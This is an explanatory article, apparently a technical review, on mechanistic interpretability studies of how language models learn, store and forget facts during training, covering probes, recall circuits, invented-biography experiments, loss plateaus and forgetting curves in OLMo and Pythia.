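# Mechanistic interpretability tools for studying how language models acquire and update knowledge during training

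## What it means for a language model to know a fact, and how its training is recorded

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It learns facts through training. Its developers start with random weights (the numbers that determine how the network computes) and repeatedly adjust them to improve the network's predictions on a very large collection of text. At some point during training, the model begins to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers want to know when that happens, which parts of the network carry the fact, and what happens to it as training continues on other text.

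*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of that work examines finished models. To study learning, researchers apply the same tools to checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, and compare the results.

### Four senses of knowing

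Here, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Inside-Out*. They use triples because these are easy to grade and help to exclude questions that are ambiguous or easy to guess. Results about triples may not hold for other kinds of knowledge, such as grammar or why a war began.

"Knowing" gives more trouble. Many papers follow a test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, under which a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank of a sentence correctly. But a model may answer "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is" and "Hamburg" to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called", an example from Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*. Whether such a model knows the capital of Germany depends on what one wants from it, and researchers have wanted at least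 four things:

- The model can repeat a sentence from its training text. This may amount to no more than a memorised string.
- The model gives the right object when the question comes in new wording.
- The model can use the fact in a further inference. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.
- The fact is decodable: a probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, can recover it, whether or not the model itself ever uses it.

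In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages with new information into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and tested repetition, rewording and inference separately. Right after an update on the inserted passage, the probability of the correct words rose on all three tests, most for repetition and least for inference. A date for when the model learned a fact is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

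The choice of test matters for updated facts too. Fierro and colleagues observe that papers on editing a model's knowledge usually count a fact as known before the edit if the model gives one correct completion, but count the edit as successful only if the model answers correctly across paraphrases. They also compared five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. One of the definitions requires the model to accept everything that follows logically from the fact, which no finite test could fully check.

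To measure what a model knows, Gekhman and colleagues collect correct and incorrect candidate answers to each question, score every candidate, and compute the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, if "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are correct and "London" and "Lyon" are incorrect, there are four pairs, and a model that ranks three of them correctly scores 0.75. The candidates' scores can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words (external knowledge) or from a linear probe on its internal states (internal knowledge).

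Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, Gekhman and colleagues found more knowledge with the probe than with any external score in all three models they tested, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, they trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so its score reflects what it learned to extract from the activations, which may be more than the model's own later layers extract.

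### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and "The capital of France is" is enough to show how one works.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model). Suppose it splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. It splits rarer names into fragments, so the runner Pietro Mennea's name becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea.

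During training, the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text. If that token is "Paris", the next-token loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to "Paris". At a probability of 1% the loss is 4.6; at 50% it is 0.7. The training procedure averages this loss over all positions in a batch of text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. The loss doesn't distinguish tokens that state facts from other tokens, so "Paris" and a comma have equal weight in the average.

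Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and each position keeps its own running vector as the computation goes up through the layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds two terms to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field's methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that researchers can therefore split a prediction into the shares of individual components.

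The attention output comes from several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at this and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a transformed weighted average of those vectors to the current position. Because a head never uses later positions, information can move from "France" to "is" but not back.

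The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of it as a key-value memory, in which each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the vector and the matching column of the second adds a vector to the residual stream. In GPT-J and the Pythia models, discussed below, the feed-forward layer runs in parallel with the attention in the same layer, so it does not use that attention's output.

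After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position, above "is", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers computed along the way are activations. They exist only while the model processes this text, whereas the weights persist. A fact that the model can recall without help from the prompt must be stored in the weights somehow, but most methods study it through activations.

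### The standard account of recall

Most later work on how "Paris" gets from the weights to the last position starts with a 2023 account that has three steps. First, early layers combine the subject's tokens at its last token, and feed-forward layers there add many of the subject's attributes (for France, perhaps its language and currency along with its capital). Second, information about the relation, here "capital of", moves to the final position. Third, attention heads in later layers extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject vector and carry it to the final position, where it becomes the prediction.

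Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, based this account on experiments with GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. They tested each model on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, mainly by knocking out connections between positions. When they blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, which is why they concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before the answer is extracted.

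To see what the subject vector contained, they converted it into vocabulary tokens as if it were the model's final output, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens did. Switching off the early feed-forward layers lowered that share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

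For the last step, Geva and colleagues converted the attention output at the final position into tokens and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. In GPT-2 it did in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for the feed-forward output. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the tokens that the subject vector favoured, so the heads were selecting information from that vector and not just copying it. For nearly a third of the prompts, however, the answer did not rank first in the attention output of any layer. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the conversion into tokens is an approximation, and it is less accurate in early layers.

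A narrower study fills in the middle of this picture. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. The first two layers brought the parts of the name together at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turned that combination into a vector from which a simple linear formula could read off the sport, and heads from layer 16 upwards carried the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 on with a linear readout built from the weights of a single head, accuracy dropped only from 100% to 98%. Applied as early as layer 6, the readout was right about 90% of the time. It also worked nearly as well when the prompt held only the athlete's name, so the model adds the sport whether or not the text is about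 sport. (France, as a single token, would need no such gathering of name parts.)

The team did not manage to explain how the five feed-forward layers, which contain some 50,000 neurons, perform the lookup. Google DeepMind argued in a later post that there may be little to explain. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. When no general rule connects the cases, the intermediate steps of the computation need not correspond to anything a person could name, and the lookup table itself may be the only full description. The argument applies to pure memorisation, and many facts allow some educated guessing. But if it is even roughly right, studies of training are more likely to find when and where a lookup forms than how it works.

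The three steps are not settled. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents recall as the work of several mechanisms whose effects add up, which fits poorly with a single path from subject to answer. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier kind of experiment on 17 models. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as expected, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model they feature is a distilled version built on Qwen, so the exception seems to be one family rather than two. One of their interventions also failed to show the effect at first, and they had to switch to a more drastic one. Still, the roles of attention and feed-forward layers evidently vary with the model's design. All of this evidence comes from finished models answering questions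 they get right, so it doesn't show in what order the steps develop during training, or whether a half-trained model recalls facts in some other way.

### Stages of training and the open model suites

A fact can appear in a model's training data at different stages. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In continual pretraining, developers train a finished model further on new text with the same next-token loss. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses a chosen dataset that is usually small and often consists of questions with example answers.

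To study any of these from the inside, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints. To connect a change in the model with its cause, they also need the training text. Few developers publish both. The Pythia suite (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), released through the research group EleutherAI, made this research practical. It contains 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One set of eight trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, all models trained on the same text in the same order.

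Every Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run about 300 billion. From step 1,000 on, consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so they would not show a fact that the model learned and lost between two of them.

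Pythia also includes a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text used at any training step, so a researcher can count how often a name appeared before a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used the suite to test whether accuracy was related to how often a task's key terms appeared in the training text. From about step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights did better on tasks whose key terms were more frequent. This link was absent at earlier checkpoints and mostly absent in smaller models throughout training.

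OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, is the other main resource. Its developers publish checkpoints, the training text (Dolma) and, for some versions, the order in which training used that text. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes how Chang and colleagues restarted training from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted their own passages into otherwise unchanged batches. Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that no other sufficiently good model came with both its data and its intermediate checkpoints. Pythia has both, so his claim depends on what counts as sufficiently good. Still, the shortage of such models explains why so many studies use the same two families, and why findings about how facts form come from models much weaker than the strongest ones in use.

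Researchers can use these materials to gather several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Querying successive checkpoints shows what a model can produce at each point in training. Training small models from scratch on invented facts, such as biographies of fictional people, shows how the amount and variety of text affect learning, because the experimenter controls all of the text. Inserting facts into a real pretraining run shows how quickly a larger model gains and loses them while it trains on other text. Probes test whether a fact is decodable, though Barez and colleagues caution that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions. Activation patching, of which causal tracing is one form, tests whether an answer depends on a particular internal state by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output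 changes. Some researchers follow a circuit, the subset of components that seems to account for a behaviour, across checkpoints to see whether the same components remain responsible. Sparse autoencoders show what a given checkpoint represents by breaking activations down into features, directions that each appear to represent one property of the input. Crosscoders fit one shared set of features to several checkpoints and can indicate when a feature emerges or fades. Experiments that teach a finished model new or contradictory facts test whether the old fact has been erased or has only become inaccessible.

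## Small models trained from scratch on invented facts

A model trained on web text may answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" because it extracted the city from a biography, or because its training text contained the same question with the answer. Removing the question from the text does not rule out the second explanation, since a reworded or French version may remain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and wrote short biographies from sentence templates. Then they trained small transformers from random weights on these biographies alone. One of the people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

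The generator picks most attributes at random and independently, so Forger's birth city doesn't help predict her major, and a model that reliably names such majors must have stored them. (The city of work is an exception in these first biographies because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Later researchers removed the link.) The experimenter also knows how often each fact appeared in training, which is hard to establish for web text because a fact can appear in many different wordings. Because the sentences come from templates, a researcher can hold some templates back and test the model on a sentence about that person that wasn't in its training data, so a correct answer can't come from a memorised string.

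### How wording affects storage

Allen-Zhu and Li first pretrained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on one biography per person, each with six sentences in the same order. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text.

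Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. It was 41% with rewording alone and 70% when the same six sentences appeared in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer's activations at the positions just before each attribute appears in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probes could barely decode the employer (about 2% accuracy, close to guessing) until the position immediately before the text states it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. By then the model had read the birth date, the university and the major, so it had apparently tied the employer to the preceding text as a whole. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes could decode all six attributes almost perfectly from the earliest of these positions,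 where the model had read the name but no attributes.

Some evidence suggests that this location matters for answering questions. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes on inputs containing only the person's name. Across versions of the training text, the probes' accuracy closely followed the models' accuracy on questions.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a simplified one-layer transformer. In their analysis, a token receives less attention when it appears with more varied answers. If each person has a single fixed biography, the wording of a sentence helps to predict the answer, but if the wording varies, each template word appears with many different answers and attention shifts to the name. In the one-layer models they trained, attention and their measure of answer diversity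 had a correlation below −0.8. They also reproduced the behavioural result with larger models and 120,000 invented people. With one biography per person, a Pythia-160M model's accuracy on the first token of an attribute was 96% on the training text but 15% on new biographies. With five biographies per person, accuracy was about 95% on both.

Varying the text about some people also helps a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a population with one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, and its accuracy on questions about the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the extra biographies seem to help only if they resemble the single biographies in form.

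Adding questions early also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining text, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The model first learned about the people in the questions, and became accurate on everyone else's biographies and on questions about them only much later.

### The no-knowledge baseline and the plateau

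The probes described so far examined models after training, so they show where a fact is stored but not when the model learned it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) redesigned the biographies to follow learning across checkpoints. Their standard model has 8 layers and 44 million weights, excluding the token embeddings (the vectors that represent vocabulary tokens). It trains on biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 newly generated biographies per step, or about 32 per person over the whole run. Each person has six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location.

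There are 25 templates for each attribute. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues use 20 in training and keep five for testing, and the split varies from person to person. A person's test templates therefore appear in training only in other people's biographies. Every sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". Predicting "Shanghai" is then the same task as answering a question about Zhu's birthplace, so the researchers can measure recall at any checkpoint without fine-tuning the model to answer questions.

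They measure knowledge by the loss on the attribute values and compare it with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the lowest average loss that a model could reach without information about individual people. Suppose a model has learned which 200 universities occur in the biographies but not who attended which. Since all are equally likely, its best strategy is to give each a probability of 1/200, and its loss is then

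−ln(1/200) = ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. If a university's name takes several tokens, their losses add up to the loss for the whole name, because their probabilities multiply. Guessing uniformly among the 100 majors gives a loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The same calculation gives 6.2 nats for the 500 companies, 6.7 for each of the two places drawn from 800 cities, and about 11.2 for a birth date whose year, month and day are chosen independently. The average over the six attributes is roughly 6.8 nats. A model whose average loss on the test sentences stays below this must have stored something about particular people.

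The loss goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, it falls to the baseline as the model learns which values go with each kind of attribute. It then stays at the baseline for a long time, while the model gets almost no attributes right. Finally, the loss drops below the baseline and accuracy climbs as the model learns which values belong to each person. This pattern persisted when Zucchet and colleagues changed the learning rate, the batch size and the number of people, and used models with up to 400 million weights.

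The plateau in the middle lengthens almost linearly with the number of people. If the population doubles, each person appears half as often, so the model seems to need a roughly constant number of biographies per person before it starts to learn about individuals. This suggests a statistical explanation, in which a model must be trained on several biographies of the same person to detect that the values belong to that person. The plateau could also be due to optimisation, as the weights may be at a point where the loss surface is nearly flat and each training step changes little. Zucchet and colleagues take the linear growth as support for the statistical explanation, but an optimisation account could predict it too, since each person in a larger population contributes a smaller share of every weight update.

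### Training a model with another model's attention

The model changes during the plateau even though the loss barely moves. In the standard account of recall, attention heads carry the requested attribute from the last token of the name to the position where the model predicts it. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that these heads form during the plateau and that learning is slow until they exist. When the model wrongly predicts Zhu's birthplace, training passes the error backwards through the attention heads. If the heads attend mostly to words such as "is a native of", little of the correction reaches the name, where the feed-forward layers could store the fact.

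If that is right, a model that has good attention patterns from the start should learn faster. (A head's attention pattern is the set of weights with which it averages over positions.) They tested this as follows:

1. Train a reference model in the usual way and save checkpoints between step 0 and step 16,000.
2. Start a new model from the same initial weights.
3. Run each batch of text through one reference checkpoint and the new model side by side. At every layer, replace the new model's attention pattern with the one that the reference checkpoint computes for the same text.
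4. Update the new model's other weights, including its feed-forward layers and the weights that determine what information each head carries. Leave the reference checkpoint unchanged.
5. Repeat the whole run with a different reference checkpoint and compare the results.

Unlike in ordinary activation patching, the replacement lasts through training, and the outcome is how well the new model learns.

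Attention patterns from later checkpoints generally helped more, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of the untrained model. At those steps the reference model was learning which values go with which kind of attribute, and its heads attended more to the words that indicate the kind and less to the name. Attention to the name from the position that predicts a value was low in this period and rose throughout the plateau. The heads that gather the parts of a name at its last token formed much sooner, within a few hundred steps.

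The experiment gives good evidence that useful attention patterns develop during the plateau and that having them is enough to remove it. It does not identify the heads responsible, because the new model receives the patterns of all heads in all layers at once. The rising attention to names fits the extraction heads of the standard account, but Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the analysis is correlational. It also doesn't measure what information the heads move, and a head that attends strongly to a name may move nothing useful from it. The same three phases appeared when they replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which passes information along the text through a running state, so a plateau does not require attention heads. Zucchet and colleagues argue that any architecture has to learn to route errors back to the name. This seems plausible, but the experiment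 with attention patterns can't test it in a model without attention.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, also found that attention improves before performance does, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. They could change the length of the plateau considerably by intervening on attention.

### When some people appear more often

Web text mentions some people far more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues numbered the people and made the probability of choosing person *i* for a biography proportional to *i*^−α. At α = 0 everyone appears equally often. At α = 0.7 the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth, and at α = 1 a thousand times as often.

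Some imbalance shortened the plateau, which was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. The plateau was longer again at higher values, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw most. The benefit of some imbalance makes sense if the attention patterns that a model develops for frequent people also work for everyone else. This transfer may also explain part of Allen-Zhu and Li's result with celebrities.

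After the plateau, the average loss over the whole population depends mainly on the people the model sees least, and it falls fastest when everyone appears equally often. The distribution that gave the best final result was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of the invented people and then on everyone equally. With a population of 128,000, it reached 94.9% accuracy. To check whether the gain came simply from concentrating on fewer people, they trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. It got 97.7% of their attributes right, but that is only 63% of the attributes in the full population.

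### Unfamiliar people and damage to old facts

As soon as a model starts to learn about individuals, it also becomes overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 such people. For an unfamiliar name, the model should spread its probability over all possible values, which gives the baseline loss. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above that baseline. For example, a model that puts 90% of its probability on one wrong university and divides the rest among the other 199 has a loss of 7.6 nats, compared with 5.3 for an even spread over all 200. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so its confidence is a partial indicator of whether a name appeared in training.

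When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of people it had not seen, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within about a hundred steps, while it learned about the new people much more slowly. The collapse was worse with more new people. The loss on the original people rose close to the baseline, although the model still got some of their attributes right. Mixing in old biographies during fine-tuning reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

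Further training was not harmful in itself. In a separate run with 128,000 people, the model got about half of the attributes right for people it had rarely seen. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to almost 70%, without a similar collapse.

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during the fine-tuning that damaged the model's recall of old facts. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention to map each of 8,192 random vectors to one of 30 values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, its performance on the old ones dropped in the same way. From this they concluded that the damage in the language model is mainly in the feed-forward layers. The small network shows that feed-forward storage alone can produce such a collapse, but not that it did so in the transformer. A more direct test would be to restore the transformer's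 old feed-forward weights and check whether it recalls the facts again. In further runs, they trained a model on one group of people after another. Performance on an earlier group sometimes improved after its initial drop, although the model saw no more text about that group, so some of the lost facts may have remained in the weights.

### Facts as sums of vectors

Why would learning about new people damage facts about old ones? A plausible answer starts from how a single matrix can store many facts at once. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse this mathematically. An associative memory stores pairs of inputs and outputs. Give each input *x* a random vector *e*ₓ of length one with *d* entries, and each output *y* a random vector *u*ᵧ of the same kind. For each pair to be stored, multiply the output vector by the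 transposed input vector, which gives a *d* × *d* matrix, and add up the matrices:

*W* = sum over all pairs of *u*ᵧ *e*ₓᵀ

A lookup of *x* multiplies *W* by *e*ₓ and chooses the output whose vector best matches the result. The right output gets a score of about 1, because *e*ₓᵀ*e*ₓ = 1. The other pairs add noise, because two random vectors typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. Each of these pairs therefore contributes an error of about 1/*d* to a candidate's score, and *N* such errors with random signs add up to about √*N*/*d*. The noise is small when *N* is well below *d*².

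*W* has *d*² entries, and the number of facts it can hold grows in proportion to that count, apart from logarithmic factors. With *d* = 512, that is on the order of 262,000 pairs, less a logarithmic factor. Exactly perpendicular vectors would produce no noise, but a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 of them. Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer feed-forward network, whose capacity grows with *d* times the number of hidden neurons.

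The noise term suggests how interference could arise, since each new pair added to the same matrix makes looking up every old pair slightly less reliable. This is only an interpretation of Zucchet and colleagues' results, because the theory concerns what a matrix can hold and does not cover fine-tuning.

Nichani and colleagues then study a task closer to factual recall. Each sequence contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict the matching object. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer perfectly if either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, provided the attention also has enough capacity to pick the subject and relation out of the noise. When they trained models of many shapes, the maximum number of facts a model could store grew linearly with its total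 number of weights, and more attention could compensate for a smaller feed-forward layer, or the reverse. In this setting, facts don't have to be stored in any one part of the transformer.

To study the order of learning, Nichani and colleagues simplify further. They drop the normalisation that makes attention weights sum to one, use perpendicular vectors, remove the feed-forward layer and analyse idealised training in infinitely small steps on the full data distribution. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model provably learns about relations first. At some point, when asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. In an experiment with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss began near ln 32 (3.5 nats), levelled off at ln 8 (2.1 nats), which is the no-knowledge baseline for this task, and then went to zero. The experiment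 used only 16 subjects, while the proof would require at least 128, so the pattern seems to hold more widely than the theorem. It also appeared in a trained model with ordinary attention and random vectors.

In the theory's idealised training, the plateau must come from optimisation, because the model always trains on the full data distribution and never has to wait for a second or third text about a subject. The need to see several biographies may still lengthen the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' models, but it isn't the only possible cause.

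Some of these simplifications matter for storage. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a related one-layer model with random vectors and a limited number of training examples. The analysis covered only three training steps and a task without separate relations. For short sequences, the model could reach the best possible capacity with about as much data as it needs to see every token. For longer sequences, it needed either more data or longer vectors, and longer vectors mean more weights per fact. A matrix may therefore have room for far more facts than training can store in it.

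### Differences from pretraining on the web

Real facts are correlated. Wang and colleagues mention, for example, that a person born in China is more likely to be called Chen. A model can use such correlations to guess a birthplace without having read about the person, so the no-knowledge baseline for web text is harder to calculate than ln 200. A loss below the average for a relation may therefore reflect good guessing.

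The length of the plateau is also hard to extrapolate to ordinary pretraining. In the biographies, the model learns to attend to names and learns its first facts about individuals in the same run, and all facts share the same form. A large model presumably develops heads for recall early and then uses them for any new person, as the runs that start with a subset of people suggest, so a fact that first appears late in pretraining need not have its own plateau. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that plateaus occur in ordinary pretraining whenever a task depends on a circuit that has not yet formed, but the overall loss combines so many tasks that it could hide them. Gopalani and Hu found two other signs of the plateaus they studied, repetitive output and nearly parallel internal vectors for different tokens, early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, though neither sign is specific to facts.

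The attention patterns improve before the model can recall anything, which has attracted interest as a possible early warning. Barez and colleagues cite this order as evidence that such a lead time can exist. They caution that in nearly all studies of this kind, researchers first analysed the finished mechanism and then searched earlier checkpoints for it, so no one has yet shown that they could have predicted the change.

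Many facts on the web also appear only a few times, far apart and between texts about other things. The invented facts are repeated more often. Zucchet and colleagues' model is trained on about 32 biographies of each person, all with the same six facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, use training runs in which the model is trained on each fact 1,000 times. Training on invented biographies also switches from old to new material more abruptly than pretraining normally does. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this is why they observed stronger forgetting than Chang and colleagues had found after inserting passages into OLMo's training.

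## New facts inserted into a real pretraining run

The biography studies used training text that was fully controlled and therefore unlike a normal pretraining corpus. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues instead inserted invented facts into OLMo's normal training. They resumed training the 7B and 1B models with the original optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They therefore knew every step at which the model trained on these facts.

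Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia and divided them into three groups of 40. They inserted the first group into the training data ten times, word for word, 100 steps apart. The second group appeared at the same steps but in new wording each time, and the third appeared only once, at the start. The insertions ended after 1,000 steps, and training continued on ordinary text for another 1,500.

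Each passage came with 15 test sentences that end in a short target phrase (1,800 sentences in all), five for each of the three tests mentioned earlier: repetition (memorisation), rewording, and inference from several statements (composition). For example, a sentence about political reform on Mars ends with "Zorgon's leadership", and the score is the log-probability that the model gives to those two words. This measure detects progress long before a model could answer a question, because even a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a gain of 4.6 nats.

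The composition test seems easier than its name suggests. In one test sentence, the model has to fill in what the Martian government launched, and a single sentence of the passage contains the answer.

### Gains, losses and the forgetting curve

The log-probability rose after each exposure, then partly fell back as the model trained on other text. With ten exposures, each new rise began before the previous gain had disappeared, so the log-probability climbed overall. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains, partly losing each one before the next. The model can produce the fact once the total is high enough.

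They define two quantities to describe this. The optimiser spreads the effect of a batch over several later steps, so they first find the peak, which is the highest log-probability within 50 steps of the exposure. Then:

effectivity = log-probability at the peak − log-probability just before the exposure

retainability after *t* steps = (log-probability *t* steps after the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

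If a phrase had a log-probability of −10 before the first exposure, −6 at the last peak and −8 some time later, its retainability at that time is 0.5. Effectivity was highest at the first exposure and roughly constant after that.

Average retainability fell along a nearly straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. The slope of that line is their measure of how fast a model forgets. For the OLMo-7B checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, with paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences, the slope was 0.23, and the line would reach zero after about 87 billion tokens. A step covers 4.2 million tokens, so the fitted curve is approximately

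*R*(*t*) = 0.99 − 0.23 log₁₀ *t*

The model keeps 53% of the gain after 100 steps and 30% after 1,000. If the trend continues, it will keep 7% after 10,000 steps and nothing after about 20,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law. The term fits the probability, which falls as a power of *t* when its logarithm falls in proportion to log *t*.

The table assumes that a phrase starts at a probability of 0.1%, each exposure adds 1 nat to its log probability, and every gain fades along this curve independently of the others. It gives the total gain that remains after 20 exposures, just before the 21st.

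| Steps between exposures | Remaining gain (nats) | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.11% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The model learns the phrase when it appears every 100 steps, but when it appears every 25,000 steps, each gain is gone before the next exposure, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the interval beyond which this happens the learnability threshold, and they expect a model to learn any fact that returns sooner. The table suggests that this is too optimistic. An interval of 10,000 steps is well below the threshold, but the total gain never exceeds about 1.1 nats, even right after an exposure, because old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive. Adding up the gains is a simplification, though, and the 1 nat is an arbitrary figure. Chang and colleagues did not measure how the total develops at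 different intervals.

The threshold is also an extrapolation, because they followed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps. A longer run on a newer model offers a partial check. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted 7,814 documents, most of them real papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. They randomly chose which document of each matched pair to insert, and used the public model from the same stage, trained on otherwise identical data, as the control. They measured the log-probability of whole documents, so the results concern text, not facts specifically.

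For new documents inserted once, 68% of the gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are relative to the first measurement, taken an average of 495 steps after exposure, when much of the gain had probably already been lost. Dividing Chang and colleagues' curve by its own value at 495 steps gives 70% at 1,500 steps, 38% at 5,000, and 10% at 14,000. The close match at the shorter intervals may be partly luck, because the models and measures differ. At the longest interval, Banaei and colleagues found more retention than the curve predicts. Their learning rate was falling to zero, which slows forgetting, but the curve may also flatten before it reaches zero, in which case there would be no sharp threshold.

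Their experiment also shows that forgetting may not be visible in the final checkpoint. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps gained 0.084 nats per token at their peak and kept 21% of that gain. Those inserted after step 20,000 gained only 0.022 nats, because the learning rate was lower by then, but kept 82%. Both groups finished with a gain of about 0.018 nats, so examining only the finished model would suggest that it forgets nothing.

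### Model size, training stage and batch size

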